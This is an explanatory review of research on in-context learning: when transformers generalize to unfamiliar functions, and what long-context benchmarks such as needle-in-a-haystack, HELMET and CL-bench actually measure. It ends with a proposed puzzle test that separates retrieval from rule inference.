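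Each model had to estimate the function, work out the query's class and copy the label from an example of the same class. Of three models trained on different ranges of labels, only the one with the widest range, about 1,900 different sets, succeeded with labels it had never seen.

The researchers then assigned the classes with a quadratic function. All three models failed, even though the correct label was in the prompt, and a wider range of training labels no longer helped. The model could copy an unfamiliar label, but it couldn't identify which examples belonged to the same class as the query. Success with "foo" and "bar" therefore doesn't show that a model can learn a new way to classify the inputs.

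A test with ordinary sentences fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave a language model sentences that it could sort by sentiment, topic or continent, and labeled them with meaningless strings such as "RqF". With more examples, the model used the right criterion more often. It had presumably learned all three criteria in training, so this is task recognition.

### Whether the Llama test was fair

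The most direct evidence about language models comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that Llama-3-8B could look up the labels of words in its prompt but could not learn the random mapping that produced them. But the classification version of this test requires much more learning than the retrieval version. In the retrieval version, seeing each of the ten word-label pairs once is enough. In the classification version, the mapping takes the first 30 of the 4,096 numbers that Llama uses to represent each word, computes a score for each of the ten classes with random weights, and picks the class with the highest score. A learner given this procedure would still have to estimate the 300 weights.

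A label chosen from ten classes supplies at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information. The retrieval version had 200 pairs, and 200 labels in the classification version would supply at most 664 bits, or about two bits for each of the $30 \times 10 = 300$ weights. If the 30 relevant numbers aren't identified in advance, the learner has to estimate $4{,}096 \times 10 = 40{,}960$ weights from the same 664 bits.

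Consider a learner that averages the vectors of the words seen with each label, then chooses the label whose average best matches the query. Suppose the numbers in the vectors are independent and random. A rough calculation shows that after 200 examples, this learner would be right about half the time using only the 30 relevant numbers, but about 13 percent of the time using all 4,096. Llama's poor accuracy is therefore roughly what we should expect from any simple learner that doesn't isolate the relevant numbers.

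A smaller model, a GPT-2, learned a version of this task, but Wang and colleagues gave it vectors of only 20 numbers per word, and training taught it what kind of mapping to expect. This control shows that a prompt can contain enough information for a learner that has the right prior and a much smaller problem to solve. It leaves open whether any learner could solve Llama's version without that prior.

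A better control would fit a linear classifier to the same word vectors and examples that Llama received. If the classifier also stayed near 10 percent, Llama's failure would be little evidence about its ability to learn new functions. The experiment is good evidence that Llama can't learn every mapping from a prompt, but without this control it is weak evidence that the mapping's novelty, rather than its difficulty, caused the failure.

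### Linear functions from part of a sphere

Goddard and colleagues found much more success with new functions from a known family. Their functions were all linear, with ten inputs and ten weights:

$$y = w \cdot x.$$

Every weight vector $w$ must have length 1, so each function is a point on the surface of a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The angle between two points measures how different the functions are. At 180 degrees, one function always gives the negative of the other's output.

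The training functions came from a *cap* of the sphere, the set of all points within an angle $\phi$ of a fixed pole. The cap covers half the sphere when $\phi$ is 90 degrees and the whole sphere when it is 180. The researchers trained 12 transformers with caps from 15 to 180 degrees, then tested each on functions at every distance from the pole. Each prompt had 50 examples.

Models trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well on new functions inside the cap but worse outside it, although those with caps of at least 45 degrees had some success there. Models trained on caps of about 120 degrees or more did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole, where there had been no training functions. Adding noise to the outputs moved the transition to about 135 degrees.

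These models did better on functions outside the cap than an ideal Bayesian learner that used the training distribution as its prior. That learner would estimate the weights as

$$\hat w = \frac{\int w\; p(w) \prod_k p(y_k \mid x_k, w)\, dw}{\int p(w) \prod_k p(y_k \mid x_k, w)\, dw},$$

where $p(w)$ is zero outside the cap. Goddard and colleagues point out that the best it can hope for is to choose the function in the cap that is closest to the true one. If the cap extends to 120 degrees and the true function is at 175 degrees, the closest one is 55 degrees away. The squared error is then

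$$2 - 2\cos 55^\circ \approx 0.85,$$

where the largest possible error is 4. The transformers' error was close to zero.

The Bayesian formula still holds, but with the prior the model has learned, which can differ from the training distribution. A transformer trained on functions from a wide cap of the sphere acts as if its prior included the whole sphere, so it generalizes to the functions outside the cap.

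Models trained on narrow caps learned something about the caps' boundaries. Inside the cap, they needed fewer examples than least squares because training had already given them a rough estimate of the weights. Models trained on wide caps did about as well as least squares, which assumes nothing about the direction of the weights. Training on a narrow cap thus improves accuracy on short prompts but worsens predictions for unfamiliar functions.

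In ten dimensions, the 120-degree threshold is less impressive than it sounds, because most of a sphere's surface is near its equator. A 120-degree cap covers about 94 percent of the surface, so the model has to generalize to only the remaining 6 percent. But the share covered can't explain the threshold, because Goddard and colleagues found a similar one in three dimensions, where the same cap covers just 75 percent. Reducing the number of layers from ten to two or three didn't change the threshold either.

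### Number and variety of training functions

In those runs, the cap was the only limit on the training functions. Goddard and colleagues then also varied the number of different functions, from 4 to 2,048. With 12 caps, ten numbers of functions and four repeats of each combination, they trained 480 models. These fell into three regimes:

- **Memorization:** with too few functions, the model did well only on those it had trained on and failed on new ones even inside the cap.
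- **Generalization within the cap:** with many functions from a narrow cap, the model learned new functions inside it but not outside.
- **Generalization to the whole sphere:** with many functions from a wide cap, the model also learned functions outside it.

A large number of similar functions is therefore not enough. This may partly explain why a million linear functions didn't help Wang and colleagues' model with quadratic ones.

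Goddard and colleagues saw similar transitions when each output was one of two classes and when the functions were small neural networks. For the networks, the threshold was about 60 or 135 degrees, depending on how they drew the weights. In all these tests, the new functions still belonged to the same family as the training functions.

### Combining familiar functions

Kwon and colleagues proved when this kind of generalization is possible in a simpler model, a single layer of linear attention. Suppose a model trains only on functions of the form $y = a x_1$, with different values of $a$, and never needs the second input. The test function is

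$$y = \cos\theta\; x_1 + \sin\theta\; x_2.$$

The model has learned to ignore $x_2$, so with enough examples it predicts $\cos\theta\, x_1$. If the inputs have a variance of 1, its mean squared error is $\sin^2\theta$, which grows from 0 to 1 as the angle $\theta$ grows from 0 to 90 degrees. If the training functions vary in $r$ independent directions and the test functions are all at an angle $\theta$ to them, the error becomes

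$$r \sin^2\theta + \sigma^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. More examples don't reduce this error. A small GPT-2 model that the researchers trained on the same data had almost exactly the error that the formula predicts.

Now suppose some training prompts use $y = a x_1$ and others use $y = b x_2$, but none uses both inputs. Kwon and colleagues proved that the model can then learn any combination of the two, such as $y = x_1 + x_2$. The best weights for a single linear attention layer make it take one step of gradient descent and then project the result onto the *span* of the training functions, meaning everything that can result from adding multiples of them. If the columns of $U$ are independent directions that cover this span, the prediction approaches

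$$\hat y = x^\top U U^\top w.$$

When the true weights $w$ are in the span, $U U^\top w = w$ and the prediction is exact.

An ideal Bayesian learner would do worse here. In training, the function always used either $x_1$ or $x_2$, so the learner would give combinations of them no probability and try to infer which one was used. A single linear attention layer generalizes because it is too simple to select between them. GPT-2 is more flexible, but it generalized in the same way.

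The result also held for curved functions. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on functions that were each a multiple of one of three cosines, and its error on weighted sums of those cosines was negligible. When they trained it on only one of the cosines, its error grew as the test functions moved further from that cosine.

This seems to conflict with the erratic predictions that Yadlowsky and colleagues found for sums of linear functions and sinusoids. The results probably differ because the three cosines had fixed shapes and only their weights changed. The sinusoids had many different frequencies, so fitting the weights of a few fixed shapes could not produce all of them.

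The span can't be the whole explanation, because the functions in even a 15-degree cap span all ten dimensions, yet models trained on narrow caps failed outside them. Kwon and colleagues used training weights centred on zero, whereas the weights in a narrow cap all point in roughly the same direction. A model can use that shared direction to predict better in training, but it then predicts worse on weights that don't share it.

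In *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) derived an upper limit on the error that applies to many kinds of function. The limit increases with the *Wasserstein distance* between the training and test task distributions, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A model's error can be much lower than this limit. The models trained on wide caps, for example, did about as well on distant functions as on nearby ones.

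### Why the results differ

The positive and negative results are mostly compatible once we compare what changed between training and testing:

| Experiment | Training functions | Test functions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadlowsky and colleagues | Linear functions and sinusoids | Sums of the two | Erratic when both parts matter |
| Wang and colleagues | Linear | Quadratic | Similar to a linear fit |
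| Goddard and colleagues, narrow cap | Similar linear functions | Very different linear functions | Large errors |
| Goddard and colleagues, wide cap | Varied linear functions | Other linear functions | Small errors |
| Kwon and colleagues, one cosine | Multiples of one cosine | Sums with other cosines | Errors grow with distance |
| Kwon and colleagues, three cosines | Multiples of each cosine | Sums of the three | Small errors |

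Transformers can learn functions outside the range they trained on if the same fitting procedure works for the new functions and the training functions varied enough. They fail when a new function requires a different procedure, and they can fail even when it belongs to a familiar family. Goddard and colleagues mention a study in which transformers failed on linear functions whose weights were orthogonal to all those in training.

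Whether a function belongs to a known family depends on how the model represents the inputs. A quadratic function is new to a model that has only fitted lines to $x$, but it is linear in $x^2$. A model that has learned to compute $x^2$ for other reasons might therefore fit the quadratic the same way it fits a line. Language models learn many such features from text, so functions that would be new to a small transformer trained only on lines may often fall within families that language models can already fit.

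### When the examples switch to another function

Each prompt so far used one function throughout. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the function changes partway through. They trained small transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs, then gave the models up to 20 linear examples followed by up to 20 quadratic ones and had them predict the next quadratic output.

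A few quadratic examples alone reduced the error almost to zero. When linear examples came first, the error was higher, and it generally grew with their number. Each further quadratic example reduced the error by less than the one before. When there were very few quadratic examples, though, a small number of linear ones reduced the error, possibly because they steered the model towards smaller weights.

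The amount of interference also depended on the order of training. Models trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest. Those trained on both in random order recovered least, and those trained first on linear functions and then on both were in between.

The fast recovery may partly result from forgetting. When Rød and colleagues reversed the test, so that quadratic examples came first and the model had to predict a linear output, the models trained on quadratic functions last did much worse. They seem to have been good at switching to quadratic functions because they had partly lost the ability to fit linear ones.

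During training, the function never changed within a prompt. In Bayesian terms, this training gave no reason to assign such a change any probability, so it was reasonable for the models to treat all the examples as evidence about one function. The experiment shows that this assumption can persist despite clear evidence against it. Rød and colleagues caution that their results come from small transformers and don't measure how much interference would occur in large language models.

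### Current models on unfamiliar languages

Small transformers trained on a few families of functions may not be a good guide to current language models. A stronger test gives current models new problems whose rules they are very unlikely to know. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) used the problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before they were published. Contestants typically receive some sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and have to work out the rules and use them to translate new sentences. They can copy some of the words from the examples, but the answers often require forms that appear nowhere in the problem.

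Members of the olympiad's jury graded the models' answers and explanations by the same criteria as those of the human contestants, without knowing which model had produced them:

| System | Jury score | Equivalent result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | Gold medal (70.0 or more) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | Silver medal (58.4 or more) |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 | Below the median contestant |
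| Best entry limited to one small GPU and 30 minutes | 5.9 | Bottom 5 percent |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth. The third system did poorly even though it had an unfair advantage: the researchers scored four of its answers to each task and kept the best one.

The models could have learned something about the languages in training. Sánchez and colleagues tested this by asking nine large models to pick which of four options was a real word in a given language. GPT 5.6 Sol was right 75 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 only 52.5 percent, yet Claude did much better on the problems themselves. Removing the language names and background information lowered Claude's automatic score only from 60.1 to 57.2, well within the margin of error. Prior knowledge of these languages therefore probably explains little of Claude's success.

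This is strong evidence that a current model can infer unfamiliar rules from a few examples, but the rules are likely to come from a familiar family. Claude's training data includes a great deal about suffixes, word order and kinship terms in other languages, and a new language is likely to have similar kinds of rules. In the terms used above, inferring them is closer to inferring a new linear function than a quadratic one.

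The jury still found weaknesses. Models missed some broad patterns that human contestants found, such as a part of the verb that marks the non-recent past in Komnzo, one of the contest languages. They also sometimes explained the same feature differently in different parts of a problem, though this may be because the researchers prompted them separately for each part. Translating from English into Komnzo was much harder for the models than the reverse.

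### Rules over an invented map

Models do much worse when the structure behind a rule is arbitrary. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, assigned common words to positions on a hidden line or grid. For a grid, the prompt showed a long random walk between neighbouring words, from which a model could work out the layout. It then gave examples of a rule such as "move two places down" and ended with a new word for the model to apply the rule to. The words were unrelated in meaning, so the model had to use the layout.

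GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models had some success with lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates directly, both Gemini models tested were almost perfect. The Gemini models could therefore infer the rule from the examples, and their difficulty was working out the layout or using it.

As smaller open models read the random walk, their activations came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words represented more similarly. But this structure was weaker when the same words appeared in the examples of the rule, and the models mostly answered incorrectly. Evidently, a model can represent a pattern in the context without being able to apply it in a new task.

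### How far the older failures still apply

The olympiad results show that a failure in GPT-2 or Llama-3-8B is weak evidence about what current models can infer. Current models have trained on far more kinds of rules. The small transformers also had to produce each answer directly, while many current models reason in writing first, so they can propose a rule, check it against the examples and replace it if it doesn't fit.

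The argument about zero priors still applies, but it rules out less for a model that can write, because such a model can in principle consider any rule it can describe in words or code. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) has GPT-5 write Python functions as candidates for a hidden rule, and compares this approach with asking a model to predict the answers directly. A model may still fail to generate the right rule even if it can represent it.

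*CL-bench* (2026) suggests that inferring functions under a change of distribution remains difficult. Its 1,899 realistic tasks require new knowledge supplied in the prompt, some of which contradicts what models learned in training. Frontier models struggled, but the tasks involve following and applying information as well as inferring rules, so they don't isolate function inference.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) adapts a psychology experiment, using words and categories instead of numbers. In the original experiment, people learn that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 follow a hidden rule and propose other sets of numbers to find out what it is. Many people guess "even numbers that go up by two" and test only sets that fit their guess, so they never discover that any increasing numbers would do.

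Reasoning models generally did better, but none of the 12 models tested came close to the best possible performance. The most successful models deliberately tried examples that would disprove their current guess. In failed games, models more often proposed rules about superficial properties of the words than about their meaning.

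## What long-context benchmarks measure

Many current models accept prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and some accept millions. Developers run long-context benchmarks to check whether a model can use that much text. Most of these benchmarks test in-context retrieval, so a model can get a very high score without being able to infer a rule from the same amount of text.

### Needle-in-a-haystack tests

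The best-known long-context benchmark is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Kamradt introduced in 2023. The tester inserts an unrelated sentence (the needle) into a long text, such as a collection of essays, then gives the model the whole text and asks a question about that sentence. The tester repeats this with the needle at different depths and with texts of different lengths.

Suppose the needle is "The spare key to the boathouse is under the blue pot" and the question is "Where is the spare key to the boathouse?" A model can answer by matching the words "spare key" and "boathouse" and copying what follows, so a high score shows only that it can retrieve. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle is also unrelated to the text around it, which makes it easier to find than a detail in a real document.

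A low score is harder to interpret. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gave the test to six leading models of the time with 128,000 tokens of text. Five scored 100 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3. But Gemini scored 91.0 on a harder set of retrieval tasks at the same length, so poor retrieval probably doesn't explain its low score on the easier test.

RULER extends the needle test to 13 tasks in four categories, which *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) lists as retrieval, multi-hop tracing, aggregation and question answering. Some tasks add similar needles as distractions or require the model to find several values for one key. Others require it to follow a variable through a series of assignments or find the most common words. These tasks go beyond looking up one sentence, but none requires the model to work out an unknown function from examples.

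### Questions that share no words with the answer

The NoLiMa benchmark removes the words that the question and the needle share. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the needle, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

This is still in-context retrieval, because the name "Yuki" is in the prompt. The model needs a similarity measure that draws on world knowledge, but it doesn't have to infer a function.

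NoLiMa's questions share few words with the needle, which makes them much harder than questions a model can answer by matching words. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7 percent on NoLiMa with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2 percent with 32,000. On a question-answering task, it scored 86.4 and 77.0 percent at the same lengths. Adjusting the model's position encoding to suit the question raised the NoLiMa scores to 56.5 and 29.1 percent. This adjustment is unlikely to teach a model facts, such as where an opera house is, so part of the difficulty must be in finding the needle.

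*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adapts NoLiMa to help separate these two steps. Models have to cite the needle as well as answer the question. In some versions, a second needle states the connecting fact, so the model doesn't have to supply it from memory. In others, the second needle contradicts what the model probably learned in training.

The surrounding text also affects scores. *UNREAL* (2026) always included the relevant passage and varied the others. Passages that a search system selected for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages did.

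### Retrieval and many-example classification in HELMET

HELMET tests seven kinds of long-context task, with prompts of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. One category, synthetic recall, includes the harder needle tasks and looking up random keys in a long list. Another, classification from many examples, uses five datasets with 6 to 151 labels. Yen and colleagues replaced the labels with random numbers so that a model couldn't rely on their usual meanings.

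They used Spearman's rank correlation to test whether models that do well on one task also do well on another. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks on the two tasks, and there are $n$ models without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation between two tasks is 1 if models rank in the same order on both and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Across 35 models at 128,000 tokens, the original needle test had a correlation of at most 0.8 with each category of realistic task. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8.

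Most models scored either near 100 percent or near zero on the needle test, so its scores barely distinguish between them. Needle tasks with more distractions produced a wider spread of scores and predicted realistic performance better. The simpler test's poor prediction of realistic performance is therefore weaker evidence of separate abilities than it may seem.

The comparison between recall and many-example classification is more informative. Yen and colleagues report that classification correlates poorly with the other categories. Applying the formula to the scores they give for 22 models at 128,000 tokens yields about 0.23 for recall and classification, compared with about 0.64 for recall and answering questions from retrieved passages. Some models even changed in opposite directions as the prompts grew:

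| Model | Recall, 8K tokens | Recall, 128K | Classification, 8K | Classification, 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 99.9 | 14.6 | 68.6 | 84.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 98.9 | 12.8 | 71.3 | 84.4 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 93.5 | 91.2 | 74.2 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 96.9 | 86.0 | 70.8 | 47.1 |

These differences don't necessarily separate retrieval from function inference. In the recall tasks, the answer is in one place and a model that misses it fails, whereas in classification every label appears many times. At around 20 tokens per example, one example of each of 151 labels takes about 3,000 tokens, so a 128,000-token prompt contains each label roughly 40 times. Mistral-Nemo could do well at classification by finding any of several similar examples, even if it couldn't reliably find one particular item.

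Yen and colleagues suggest that some commercial models may have done worse than open ones at classification because of heavy instruction tuning. If so, the low correlation is partly due to post-training.

### Tasks that depend on similar examples

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested directly whether models rely on similar examples. For each query, they removed either the 10 percent of examples most similar to it or the 10 percent least similar, judged by shared words. They then computed a *sample learning ratio* over seven prompt lengths from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens:

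$$\text{SLR} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{l} \frac{\text{score without the least similar examples}}{\text{score without the most similar examples}}.$$

If a model scores 80 percent without the least similar examples and 64 percent without the most similar ones, the ratio at that length is 1.25. A ratio well above 1 means the model depends on similar examples.

Classification tasks had the highest ratios. The pattern remained when dissimilar examples with the same labels replaced the removed ones, so the loss of labels alone doesn't explain it. On two datasets of customer requests, two models with about 70 billion parameters did almost as well with the closest 10 percent of examples as with all of them, particularly in longer prompts. For most mathematics, summarization and symbolic reasoning tasks, the ratio was close to 1.

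Zou and colleagues built a benchmark called ManyICLBench from five *similar-sample* tasks and 11 *all-sample* tasks, which they describe as requiring a model to learn from all the examples. The table shows average scores for three of the 12 models:

| Model | Similar-sample, 1K tokens | 16K | 128K | All-sample, 1K tokens | 16K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 36.4 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 48.2 |
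| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.8 | 73.1 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 56.4 | 18.6 |
| Mistral-Large | 49.2 | 77.1 | 61.9 | 61.5 | 60.9 | 16.7 |

The name "all-sample" is too strong, because the ratio is also close to 1 when the examples hardly matter and removing any of them makes little difference. The all-sample scores barely changed between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens, which suggests that the models gained little from the extra examples. Zou and colleagues also found that new examples helped little more than repeated ones on some of these tasks.

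At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B got stuck in loops on mathematics problems and miscalculated a value it had got right in shorter prompts. The sharp drops at that length therefore don't specifically show a loss of function inference either. ManyICLBench works well for identifying tasks that depend on retrieval, but its other half mixes learning from examples with general problem-solving.

### Hundreds or thousands of examples

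Long prompts can also hold as many examples as people once used for fine-tuning. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tried this on five classification datasets in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised the accuracy of a long-context version of Llama 2 by an average of 36.8 percentage points.

There are two possible explanations. More examples might help the model learn the boundaries between the classes, or they might just make the prompt more likely to contain an example similar to the query, whose label the model can copy.

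Bertsch and colleagues tested whether more examples help because the model can retrieve relevant ones or because it learns a better decision boundary. They divided the examples into blocks and let each block attend only to itself, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The query could still attend to everything. On a dataset of banking questions, blocks of 50 examples preserved 95 percent of the accuracy of full attention. Adding more blocks of the same size also improved accuracy considerably. They concluded that the benefit comes mainly from retrieving more relevant examples.

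Even with this restriction, the last example in a block of 50 can attend to as many as 199 others. Because the blocks overlap, later layers can also pass on information that earlier layers collected from further away. The experiment shows that the model doesn't need direct attention between distant examples, but it doesn't rule out learning from many examples together.

Two other results favour learning over retrieval. With blocks of fewer than ten examples, accuracy was close to zero, even though the query could attend to every labelled example. If the model only had to find a similar example and copy its label, each example should have been useful on its own. On a dataset with 151 labels, grouping 1,169 examples by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points. Bertsch and colleagues take this to mean that examples need to be near others with different labels.

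Both results have other possible explanations. Small blocks create an attention pattern that was absent from the model's training, which could impair its processing in general. Grouping by label puts many examples of one class just before the query, so a model that favours recent labels would make more mistakes.

Choosing the examples by similarity to the query also mattered less as their number grew. On the banking questions, it improved accuracy by 51.5 points with one example but only 4.9 with 1,500. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) likewise found, on 18 datasets, that collecting enough examples had become more important than selecting the best ones. We would expect this trend if the model learns a general rule, but also if it retrieves, because a large random sample usually includes some examples similar to the query.

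The evidence suggests that most of the gain on these classification tasks comes from retrieval, though the model may still have to infer from the examples which similarities matter. The result could differ on other tasks. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) extends such experiments to mathematics and detective stories, where copying the answer to a similar problem would rarely work.

### New rules in a long document

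*CL-bench* tests whether a model can learn something new from a long prompt and use it. Experts wrote its 500 contexts, which include the laws of invented countries, manuals for new products and data from experiments. Without the context, a model solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks.

Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria each, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 grades the answers, and human checkers agreed with over 90 percent of its judgments in a sample of 100 answers. The first ten models tested solved an average of 17.2 percent of tasks, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent.

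These scores are low partly because the grading is so strict. If a model met each criterion with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, it would solve only

$$0.9^{16.6} \approx 17\%$$

of the tasks. Real criteria aren't independent, but a low score is clearly compatible with answers that are mostly right. About 35 percent of GPT-5.1's failed answers also had formatting errors, which needn't reflect any failure to learn the material.

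In three of the four categories in *CL-bench*, the context states the rules, and the model has to find and apply them. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 of the benchmark's requirements to their sources. The task or context explicitly stated 71.6 percent of them, and 2 percent came from implicit examples. Most of the benchmark therefore tests whether a model can follow unfamiliar instructions.

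The fourth category, with 199 of the 1,899 tasks, requires models to discover patterns in data or work out how a simulated environment behaves. The average score was lowest here, at 11.8 percent. But these contexts are also longer, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 10,400 overall, and *CL-bench* reports that scores fall as prompts get longer. GPT-5.1 also scored higher on experimental data (31.1 percent) than on the benchmark as a whole. The difference between categories is therefore weak evidence that inference is harder than applying a stated rule.

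All ten models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what models can do now. Another test, EBR-bench, suggests that in-context learning has improved since then. According to Epoch AI, models play a board game ten times, with eight practice games followed by two that count. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over the ten games. A model can improve by inferring why a strategy succeeds or by repeating moves that worked before, so this test doesn't separate in-context learning from retrieval either.

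### A test that separates them

A simple puzzle can avoid most of these problems:

> m a z o → z m o a; t e k u → k t u e; t e k o →

The rule is to write the third letter, then the first, fourth and second, so the answer is "k t o e". A benchmark of such puzzles needs four features:

1. The answer must not appear in the prompt. All the letters of "k t o e" do, but the model has to work out their order.
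2. Copying and inference must predict different answers. The closest example is "t e k u", so copying its answer gives "k t u e". The tester should record how often a model writes this, because accuracy alone doesn't distinguish copying from other mistakes.
3. The tester must draw a new rule for each prompt. Four letters have only 24 possible orders, but eight have 40,320, so a model is unlikely to have practised each one. A single example without repeated letters still determines the order, which means that failure can't result from too little information.
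4. There must be a matching retrieval test. The tester can shuffle the answers among the same examples, so that no rule connects them to the inputs, and ask for the answer to one of the listed strings. The model can then succeed only by looking it up.

Tests of in-context retrieval and in-context learning should use prompts of the same length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer prompts can hurt a model's performance even when it finds everything it needs.

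If a model fails the retrieval test, it may be unable to find the examples, so its failure on the puzzles is little evidence about whether it can infer the ordering. If it passes the retrieval test but answers "k t u e", it is copying instead of inferring. A model that passes both can learn a new ordering from its prompt. But reordering letters is a familiar kind of operation, so testing whether a model can learn an entirely new kind of function would still require controlling its training data.
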